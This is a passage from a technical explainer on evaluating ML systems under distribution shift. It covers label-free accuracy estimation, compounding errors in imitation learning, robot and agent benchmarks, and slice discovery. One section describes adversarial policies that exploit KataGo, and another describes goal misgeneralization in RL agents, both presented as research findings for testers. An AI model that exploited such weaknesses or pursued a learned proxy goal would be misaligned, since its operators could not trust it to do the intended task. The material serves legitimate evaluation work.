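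The developers can also check, without labels, whether the agreement rates lie on a line. On eight datasets where the rates did, a refined version of the method, which needs at least three models, had average errors between 0.3 and 3.9 points. On the tissue slides from WILDS, the rates were widely scattered around the line ($R^2$ of 0.226), and the average error was 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for ATC. A developer with only one model can use versions saved at different stages of its training, though the errors are slightly larger. The two lines do not match for other types of model, such as random forests.

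### Transport of predicted labels

*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses a different warning sign, a gap between how often the model predicts each label and how often that label should occur. If a fifth of frames call for a stop and the model never predicts "stop", it must be wrong at least a fifth of the time, however confident it is. The paper's method, confidence optimal transport (COT), gives every input a provisional label so that the labels overall have the same frequencies as in the old setting. It chooses the labels that best fit the model's probabilities, and the predicted error is the average mismatch that remains between the two.

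Suppose the model answers "go" on five frames, with confidences of 95%, 95%, 90%, 90% and 80%. Average confidence gives a predicted error of 10%. COT requires one of the five to be a "stop", and assigns that label to the least confident frame. This raises the mismatch on that frame from 0.2 to 0.8, and the predicted error from 10% to 22%.

COT never predicts a lower error than average confidence does. Lu and colleagues consider this an advantage because the usual methods underestimate error far more often than they overestimate it. But if "go" is the correct label for all five frames, COT has added an error that doesn't exist. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tested a method that also uses the training label frequencies as its reference. Most of its estimates were within 10 points of the true error rate, and they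 depended less on changes in the predicted labels than average confidence did.

### How the methods rank models

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods in *ODP-Bench*, which has 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by each method's predictions and by true accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

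| Test set | ATC | Agreement | COT | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, artificial corruptions | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.980 | 9 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.964 | 0.859 | 0.681 | 4 |
| Wildlife photos, new cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.796 | 2 |
| Waterbirds photographed on land | 0.219 | 0.473 | −0.960 | 1 |
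| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.922 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.786 | 1 |

Earlier papers had mostly tested their methods on artificial corruptions. Many of the methods work on these, though only 4 of the 10 were effective on ImageNet-C at its highest severity. On the tissue slides, the models ranked highest by agreement tended to be the worst. The one method that failed on CIFAR-10-C scored −0.832, so reversing its ranking would have worked well there. But it scored +0.315 on the tissue slides, so a tester without labels could not know whether to reverse the ranking.

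The last three rows are groups for which a common cue is misleading. In the CelebA training photos, most blond people are women and most men have dark hair. Models learn to use a person's sex as a cue to hair colour, and then confidently label blond men "not blond". ATC counts these confident mistakes as correct. Agreement has a similar weakness, because models trained on the same photos can learn the same cue and make the same mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that agreement can even rise when predictions are consistently wrong.

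Everyone in the CelebA test group is blond, but most people in the training photos are not. This causes another problem for COT, which assumes that many of the answers should be "not blond" and so predicts a higher error for a model that correctly answers "blond" every time.

Yu and colleagues checked whether methods fail on any test set whose images all belong to one category. They tested five methods separately on each of the seven categories in PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average correlation stayed between 0.64 and 0.79, so having only one category was not enough to cause the failure. They concluded that misleading cues play a key role, although PACS differs from the other three collections in many ways.

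The same could happen to the cart. If everyone in the first warehouse wears a yellow vest, the model may learn to detect yellow. In a warehouse with blue vests, it could output "go" with high confidence in front of a person, and other models trained on the same frames would give the same output.

A high rank correlation also doesn't mean the predicted accuracies are right. Suppose a method predicts 94%, 92% and 90% for three models whose true accuracies are 74%, 68% and 60%. The rank correlation is 1, but the predictions are 20 to 30 points too high. Conversely, agreement ranked models badly on the tissue slides in *ODP-Bench*, yet Baek and colleagues got an average error of only 5.5 points there with their own set of models. Yu and colleagues chose rank correlation because few methods predict an accuracy and because many users only need to pick the best model, but a buyer checking one model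 against a pass mark needs the predicted accuracy itself.

### Confidence combined with spread

A model that confidently gives the same answer to everything deserves suspicion. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) therefore combined confidence with the spread of a model's answers across the possible classes. The best of the 12 measures they compared uses a table $M$ with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each of $k$ answers, filled with the model's probabilities:

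$$\text{score}=\frac{\lVert M\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert M\rVert_*$ is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure its size in each independent direction. With two possible answers, a model that gives each a 50% probability on every frame scores 0.5. A model that is certain of "go" on every frame scores 0.71, and one that is certain of "go" on half the frames and "stop" on the other half scores 1.

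To convert the score into an estimate of accuracy, Deng and colleagues corrupted labelled images in many ways, measured the score and the accuracy on each version, and fitted a line. Across four groups of test sets, the average $R^2$ was 0.984, compared with 0.891 for ATC. When they ranked different models on one test set, the average rank correlation was 0.883, compared with 0.760 for ATC.

These rankings depend heavily on which models are compared. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images for ImageNet, the nuclear norm scored 0.939 in this study but only 0.260 in *ODP-Bench*, which tested different models.

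The measure also became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common class. In the cart's first warehouse, that ratio is 0.25. A fully confident model with 100% accuracy would score 0.95 there, but 1 in a warehouse where half the frames call for a stop.

### Corrections by class and outside models

An average over all classes can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the cart's confidence is 2 points too high when it answers "go" and 8 points too low when it answers "stop". If four fifths of its answers are "go", its average confidence matches its accuracy. If half are "go", its average confidence is 3 points below its accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that corrects confidence separately for each class. The paper reports that MOVAL reduced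 estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. MOVAL can also estimate sensitivity, which for the cart is the share of necessary stops that it makes. Because the cart's written claim sets a separate limit for missed stops, an estimate of sensitivity is more useful here than an estimate of overall accuracy.

Another method, FRAP, uses an outside model, such as CLIP (which matches images with text), that was trained on much broader data. It combines the two models' predictions into a substitute for the missing labels, giving more weight to the more confident model. This assumes that the outside model doesn't make the same mistakes. FRAP's average error was 6.53 points with CLIP and 7.32 with another outside model, compared with 6.72 for a version of COT. The cart's 6-point error is therefore about what testers should expect from the best current methods.

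Error is harder to estimate for language models because the text may not record what has changed. If staff at two warehouses ask the stock chatbot "Is bay 3 free?", the right answer may depend on which warehouse they are in. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that leaving out such information can make estimates too optimistic.

### Measures computed from the trained model

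Some measures need no inputs from the new setting. For example, sharpness measures how much the loss rises when the model's weights change slightly, and the input gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures can pick the model that performs best on altered CIFAR-10 images.

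Each choice received a score from 0 for the best available model to 1 for the worst. The best measures, based on sharpness and input gradients, averaged 0.132 to 0.144. Choosing by clean accuracy gave 0.178, and choosing at random gave 0.394. The uncertainty ranges of the best measures overlap with that of clean accuracy, so their advantage over it may be due to chance. Measures that worked on ordinary test images did not reliably work on altered ones, and many did little better than chance at comparing models trained with different learning rates.

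The study covered only three small types of network and artificial alterations. It also targeted the generalisation gap relative to the training set, which can be small even for a model that does badly everywhere. A buyer has little reason to rely on these measures when unlabelled frames from the new setting are available.

### When to buy labels

Testers should get labels if a ten-point error in the estimate could change their decision, or if the new setting contains things absent from training. The best methods are off by 6 to 7 points on average, so a ten-point threshold leaves some margin. That margin may be too small for unfamiliar subtypes, where ATC's average error reached 18 points.

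The cart meets both conditions. If the second warehouse requires 85% accuracy, the cart passes by ATC's estimate of 88% but fails by the agreement estimate of 84%. The building also has a new type of forklift. No method described here is nearly precise enough to check that the cart misses fewer than 1% of stops.

Estimates made without labels can still help an operator decide which of several warehouses to check first, or raise an alarm when conditions change. Most methods tend to underestimate error, so a high error estimate is a good reason to delay a launch, but a low one is not enough to approve it. The number of labels to buy depends on how precise the claim must be. Testers should label a random sample of frames. If they labelled only the frames on which the cart's model was unsure, they would miss all 34 of its confident mistakes.

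## Testing systems that act over many steps

In all the tests so far, a model's answer doesn't affect its next input, but it can when a system acts on its answers. If the cart steers itself and drifts slightly to the left, its next frame shows the aisle from a position that its human driver may never have taken. The cart's own steering has then caused a distribution shift, even though nothing else in the building has changed.

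### How errors add up over a run

Suppose a system makes an error on 1% of its steps, each independently of the others, and a run takes 100 steps. The share of runs without any error is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37,$$

so 63% of runs contain at least one. To keep 95% of runs free of errors, the system would need an error rate of about 0.05% per step.

Errors in real runs are rarely independent. If 100-step runs have an average error rate of 1% per step, 99% of runs could be free of errors (if one run in 100 goes wrong at every step), or none could be (if every run has exactly one error). Testers should therefore count failed runs directly instead of calculating the number from the error rate per step.

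The effect of an error also depends on whether the system recovers. Suppose the cart makes an error on 0.01% of its steps. If it always gets back on course by the next step, it spends an average of 0.01 steps off course in a 100-step run and 0.02 in a 200-step run. If it never gets back, the averages are about 0.5 and 2, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the average number of steps off course.

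Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that this can happen to any system trained by imitation. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and an imitating policy $\pi$ learns its rule from recordings of an expert $\pi^*$, such as a human driver. Let $e$ be the policy's error rate in the situations that the expert gets into, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the expected total cost $J$ satisfies

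$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2e .$$

The policy can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, and that mistake can worsen its performance on up to $T$ steps. Afterwards the policy may be in situations the expert never encountered, where a low $e$ does not limit its errors.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight. One of their examples is a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. If testers always supply the correct previous item, they might measure an error rate of 1%. In use, the model gets its own previous answer, so one mistake can make every later answer wrong until another mistake cancels it. Over 100 items, the paper's formula gives an average of about 29 mistakes instead of one.

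### When the cost grows more slowly

If mistakes are easy to correct, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$ rather than its square. Suppose a mistake adds at most $u$ to the cost of the whole run when an expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the policy's extra cost is then at most $uTe$, provided that $e$ is the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and $u=3$, the limit is 3, compared with 100 under the general bound. $u$ is small in a wide aisle, where a driver can steer back within a few steps, but it can be large beside the edge of a loading dock, where one mistake can ruin the rest of the run.

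Developers can lower the error rate in those situations with a method called DAgger. They run the policy, ask the expert what the right action would have been at each point, add these answers to the training data, and train again.

Foster, Block and Misra proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that recordings alone can sometimes be enough. For a given number of demonstrations, the policy's shortfall relative to the expert need only grow in proportion to the length of the run. This requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, a policy that uses the same rule at every step, and a type of model that can represent the expert's rule. Training must also use the logarithmic loss, which penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. The proof limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run, rather than the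 average error per step. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the policies did no worse relative to the expert in longer runs, after the researchers adjusted the scores for length. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), without such conditions no method can avoid a shortfall that grows with the square of the run's length in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert during training.

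Steering raises a further difficulty because a predicted angle is almost never exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. Their result covers policies that respond smoothly to their inputs and involve no randomness beyond simple noise. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that a learner can't tell apart using only the demonstrations. Imitating the wrong expert makes the system unstable.

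In a simulation of such a system, ordinary imitation drifted steadily off course. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Sending no commands still beat every trained policy in the end. Simchowitz and colleagues designed this system to be difficult, and the walking robot shows that continuous actions don't always cause errors to grow this way.

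### What recordings leave out

The cheapest way to test a steering model is to show it frames from a person's drive and count how often it picks the person's action. This measures $e$ only in situations that the person got into, so it can favour the wrong model. Here are two invented models for 200-step runs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on recorded frames | 2% | 0.2% |
| After an error | Back on course by the next step | Never gets back on course |
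| Average steps off course | 4 | 35 |

Model B makes a tenth as many errors on the recordings but spends almost nine times as long off course. Recordings also can't react, so if the cart brakes too late, the people in the recording keep walking as if it had braked in time.

Systems that act over many steps need closed-loop tests, in which the system acts, receives the inputs that its actions lead to, and gets a score for the whole run. To measure the error rate per step as well, testers can ask an expert to label inputs from the system's own runs with the correct actions, as in DAgger.

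Recordings are more useful for systems that only predict. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, tested models that predict how road users will move over the next few seconds. They took about 45,000 recorded driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and split them in three ways, each time keeping about 15% of unusual scenes out of training:

- BackgroundAgents holds back the scenes with the most road users who don't affect the car's decisions, and then deletes those road users.
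- EgoSafeShift holds back the scenes with the highest risk scores for the car.
- Environments holds back road layouts unlike the rest, mostly long, straight roads.

The researchers scored each model by comparing its errors with those of a reference. For each of five error measures $m$, they divided the reference's error by the model's error on familiar and on unfamiliar scenes, then combined the two ratios:

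$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m}\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{familiar}}}{m^{\text{model}}_{\text{familiar}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{unfamiliar}}}{m^{\text{model}}_{\text{unfamiliar}}}}$$

For the quality score, the reference is a simple model called Naive, which has no map and no information about other road users. For the stability score, it is the same type of model trained and tested on a random split. A score above 1 means smaller errors than the reference. These are the averages over the three tests:

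| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.8. Naive is the most stable model and also the least accurate by most measures.

A high score for quality can hide a safety problem. On the risky scenes, Wayformer predicted a path within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path 6.6% of the time, compared with 5.3% for Naive and 3.2% for AutoBot. Wayformer still had the best quality score on these scenes because its other errors were much smaller.

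The stability score can exceed 1 even when a model gets worse. Wayformer scored 1.03 on EgoSafeShift, although its error in predicting final positions was 11% higher on the risky scenes than on the familiar ones. Moving the risky scenes into the test set had left easier scenes in the familiar set, and the score combines results from both sets. It is therefore useful to check the errors on unfamiliar scenes as well. Even those errors don't measure how safely a car would drive if it relied on the predictions, because the recorded road users never respond to the car.

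### Unseen levels and altered scenes

Closed-loop tests are easy to run in games, since a program can generate as many levels as the testers want. Cobbe and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games with randomly generated levels, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In its hard setting, developers train an agent on 500 levels and test it on the full range. The generalisation gap is the drop in score from the training levels, which serve as the reference set. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Both sets of levels come from the same generator, so Procgen shows whether an agent has memorised its training levels, but not how it would cope with kinds of levels the generator never produces.

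Robot tests change the scene itself. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm that follows written instructions, and *See What Matters* (2026) notes that current models already score close to the maximum on it. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) therefore alters the tasks in seven ways. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) gives these success rates for a model that beat the methods it was compared with on every change except wording:

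| What changes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Lighting | 98.3% |
| Background | 93.3% |
| Sensor noise | 84.0% |
| Object layout | 82.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 80.1% |
| Camera position | 69.7% |
| Starting position of the arm | 66.0% |

The last two changes most disrupt the link between what the robot sees and how it has to move. If the camera moves, a cup that has stayed in place appears in a different part of the picture. If the arm starts elsewhere, it needs a different motion to reach the same cup. A method that helps with one kind of change may not help with others. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) presents a training method that greatly reduced failures after visual changes, but the problems with instructions and starting positions remained.

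*See What Matters* explains that LIBERO-Plus also sorts its tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four existing models completed them. The hardest tasks are therefore those that all four models failed, and a model of a different design might complete them easily.

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) instead sets the severity of each change in advance. These are some of its success rates for the robot model GR00T-N1.7:

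| What changes | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 63% | 46% | 29% |
| Noise in the gripper's position data | 59.5% | 33.5% | 16.5% |
| Camera shake | 66% | 64% | 31.5% |
| Typing errors in the instruction | 61% | 56% | 42.5% |
| Rewording of the instruction | 61.5% | 62% | 61% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 72% | 78.5% | 81.5% |

The model did better when extra objects were more numerous or prominent, which the designers had rated as more severe, so their scale did not match the difficulty for this model. Its steady score when the instruction was reworded could mean that it understands each version, or that it hardly uses the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou et al., 2025) found evidence for the second explanation. Models that scored above 90% on the original LIBERO fell to 0% in some altered settings, and some kept making the same grasping motion after the researchers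 replaced the target with an unrelated object. Testers can separate the two explanations by changing the instruction to ask for a different object and checking whether the arm's movement changes.

All these robot scores come from simulators. A simulator can repeat a run from exactly the same starting point, and its crashes harm nobody, so it is the natural place to search for rare crashes. But small errors in its physics carry into the next step, just as the policy's errors do. If simulated wheels grip slightly too well, a cart that takes corners too fast will pass the test. A simulator can also be too harsh. Navarro and colleagues warn that a model may fail against simulated hostile drivers because those drivers move implausibly.

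Testers should therefore run the same policies from matching starting positions in the simulator and in the real building, and compare how the runs fail as well as how often. Suppose the cart completes 90% of simulated runs and 88% of real ones, but its failures come from missing pallets in the simulator and from skidding in the building. The two figures then agree by coincidence, and testers could not use the simulator to find out whether new tyres help. Real trials are most useful for things that simulators model badly, such as friction, worn parts and delays between a command and the movement.

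### Repeated runs of software agents

A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. It may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, so one run per task gives little evidence of reliability. Testers run each task several times and use two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do.

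Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of runs. The first always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the second has an 80% chance on every task. Over five runs, the first scores 80% on both pass@5 and pass^5. The second scores almost 100% on pass@5 but only 33% on pass^5. A company whose staff can check the results and try again might prefer the second agent. The first is better for unattended work, as long as the company can identify the tasks the agent fails and give them to someone else.

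If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, testers can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k\approx\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With four successes in five runs and $k=3$, this gives 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the 80% success rate would give 51%, and that method overestimates on average.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each agent five times on every task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 of the original 50 because an earlier check had found errors in them. They also reworded each task in five ways, changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields, and made tools fail with a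 probability of 20%.

They measured consistency with the formula

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(2\hat p_t-1)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. An agent that fails everything gets a perfect score, so the measure needs accuracy beside it. With only five runs, it is also too generous. An agent with a 50% chance on every run should score 0, but luck would raise its average score to 0.2.

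Even so, consistency was low across all the models. Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months (moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA), while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order.

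Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well. A failed tool usually returns an error message, so the agent can notice the problem and try again. In the terms used earlier, $u$ is small. Agents varied much more in how well they handled reworded instructions, perhaps because a misunderstanding produces no error message.

These results depend on one agent program per benchmark, and other programs could give the same models different scores. The 26 customer service tasks are also too few to separate models with similar results. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Newer models broke the rules less often, and serious violations were rare.

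### Opponents trained to win

A system can have an excellent record over thousands of complete runs and still have a weakness that ordinary opponents never find. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat it. These attackers could only make legal moves, whereas the ε tests on images alter the system's inputs directly. During training, however, the attackers could query KataGo's network for its response to any position.

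A Go program normally learns by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained the attacker against fixed copies of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. When the attacker planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started with weak early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers then blocked this attack with a simple rule about passing and trained a new attacker. This one let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, because KataGo failed to detect that it was in danger. The new attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo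 at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

Both attackers lose to human amateurs. They beat KataGo by exploiting particular mistakes it makes, so testing it against strong players would never have revealed the weakness. Human experts learned to beat KataGo with the ring strategy without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions with such rings. By May 2023 it won 94.1% of games against the original attacker even without looking ahead, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Testing only against that attacker would have made the repair look successful. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo and against two repairs of their own. One repair alternated nine times between training an attacker and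 training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. The table includes one result from *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article on the same research.

| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
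| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used variants of the ring strategy. People can easily see that these variants require the same defence, but the repaired programs did not generalise from one to another. Another attacker used a new trick to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

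The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation that went into the program with nine rounds of repair, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move but 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against one fixed attacker took little computation. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. A repaired system therefore needs testing with attackers trained against the repaired version, just as a defended image model needs testing with an adaptive attack.

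### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

KataGo loses because it plays badly in certain positions, but an agent can also act skilfully and still fail because it has learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using altered versions of Procgen games. In one, they rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner of the maze during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent still found its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it went to the corner.

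In another game, the agent had to reach a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

Procgen's usual test would not have revealed the problem. If the cheese is also in the corner of every new maze, an agent that seeks the corner scores the same as one that seeks cheese. Adding more such mazes wouldn't help, because the rewards fit both goals equally well.

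Testers have to separate the intended goal from anything that accompanied it in training, and they should record where each run ends as well as whether it succeeded. Suppose an agent is trained in mazes where the cheese is always in the same corner, then reaches the cheese in only 20 of 100 mazes where it has been moved. If the agent wandered in the other 80, it may need more practice at finding its way. If it went straight to the corner in all 80, more practice in the original mazes would only make it reach the corner faster.

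The cart could learn the wrong goal in the same way. Suppose its developers train it to deliver pallets to the bay with a red sign, and that bay is always the last one on the left. The testers should move the sign to another bay and see where the cart goes, then repeat the test with no sign. Without a sign, a cart that has learned to look for the sign should stop and signal for help, while one that has learned the location will still deliver the pallet to the last bay.

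## Finding where a system fails

In the first warehouse, the cart's model got 50 of 1,000 ordinary frames wrong. That count doesn't show whether the mistakes are scattered at random or mostly happen in particular conditions, such as when someone kneels beside a pallet. This matters because operators can keep a cart out of an aisle where people kneel, but they can't plan around random mistakes. A failure region is a describable set of conditions in which a system fails far more often than it does on average.

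### Groups the testers already suspect

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 frames show a kneeling person. The testers count the results for those frames separately:

| Frames | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling person | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| All others | 920 of 950 | 97% |
| Total | 950 of 1,000 | 95% |

The kneeling frames are 5% of the total but account for 40% of the mistakes, and each of those mistakes is a missed stop. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the predefined group the system handles worst. Here that group is the kneeling frames, and the accuracy is 60%. With only 50 kneeling frames, chance could move that figure by about 14 points either way.

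Real models can have far larger gaps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained models on images that contained a misleading cue. In one task, the model had to decide whether a small red square was bright or dark, but in 98% of the images the background's brightness predicted the correct answer. The model scored 97.5% on 200 validation images, the ones used to choose between versions of a model. Four of its five mistakes were on the only four images in which the background predicted the wrong answer. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination of square and background, its accuracy was 51.1% overall and 1.8% in the worst group.

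Each of the two rare groups had two validation images, so its score could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% in such a group has a 36% chance of scoring 100%. Delzer and Bender found that groups this small made choosing between repaired models unreliable. Some repairs even appeared to work better with less accurate group labels. The cart's testers should therefore collect extra frames of kneeling people, perhaps 200, and give each one less weight when calculating overall accuracy.

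### Groups that nobody has named

Testers can only count groups that they have thought of and labelled. Slice discovery looks for the others by grouping cases on which a model makes similar mistakes. One of the best-known methods is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, designed for images and medical signals. For the cart, it would work like this:

1. **Represent the cases.** A neural network turns each frame into a list of numbers, so that frames with similar content get similar lists. Domino uses a network such as CLIP, which does the same for text.
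2. **Cluster them.** A program groups frames that look alike and on which the model makes the same kind of mistake.
3. **Describe each cluster.** The program averages the lists in a cluster and subtracts the average for the most common class in it. Without the subtraction, every cluster of stop frames might get the description "a person in a warehouse". It then picks the phrase whose own list best matches the result, such as "a person kneeling".
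4. **Test the description.** The testers collect fresh frames that fit the description, whether or not the model gets them right, and measure its accuracy on them.

In step 2, the program has to balance similar appearance against similar mistakes. Let $z$ be a frame's list of numbers, $y$ the right answer and $\hat y$ the model's answer. Domino calculates how well the frame fits cluster $j$ as

$$P(j)\;P(z\mid j)\;\big[P(y\mid j)\,P(\hat y\mid j)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

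If γ is zero, the clusters depend only on appearance. If γ is very large, a cluster might contain all the missed stops, however different they look.

Step 4 is essential because the clustering favours errors. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that gets 90% of pictures of "zebras with people" right. If a method returns only the other 10%, a tester will see a cluster of zebras with people on which accuracy is 0%, and may conclude that the model always fails on such pictures.

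*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this kind of description is wrong. The researchers showed 15 computer science students clusters of photographs from two methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, and random sets of errors for comparison. The students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then gathered up to 40 photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 percentage points below its average for that type of object.

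| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All 136 testable descriptions | 51% |

The researchers drew the matching photographs from the same collection that the methods had searched. Some may have been the errors that the description was based on, so new photographs could give lower figures.

Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the photographs in a cluster. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the clusters from the two methods. Three students saw each cluster, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the clusters.

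### How often the methods find planted failures

Researchers usually test a slice discovery method by building a model that fails on a known group and checking whether the method finds that group. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 such cases. In some the group was rare in training, in some it lacked a cue the model relied on, and in others its training labels were often wrong. Their method, Domino, identified 36% of the groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. In about 35% of cases, Domino ranked the group's exact name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases.

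Plumb and colleagues planted one to three failures in each model by mislabelling some of its training images. The table shows the share of these failures that four methods found in simple computer-drawn images and in real photographs.

| Method | Drawn images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

The results on photographs were much worse, even though the researchers relaxed the rule for what counted as finding a failure. All four methods also did worse when a model had several failures or when a failure was more specific, such as "elephants with people" instead of "zebras". On the drawn images, only 2% to 9% of the reported clusters were false. But those models were almost always wrong inside the planted groups and right 99% of the time elsewhere, which makes failures unusually easy to separate. On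 photographs, even the best method missed about half of the planted failures, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no failure region.

The newest of these comparisons is in *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026). The method works on models that first predict features a person can name, such as "water in the background", and then calculate the answer from those features. It clusters only the model's mistakes, by which features the model got wrong. The table gives the share of images from the planted group, first among a cluster's ten most typical images and then in the whole cluster.

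| Dataset | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole cluster | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 62% | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 64% | 53% | 84% | 66% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 86% | 40% | 91% | 86% |
| Sums of two digits | 41% | 2% | 100% | 95% |

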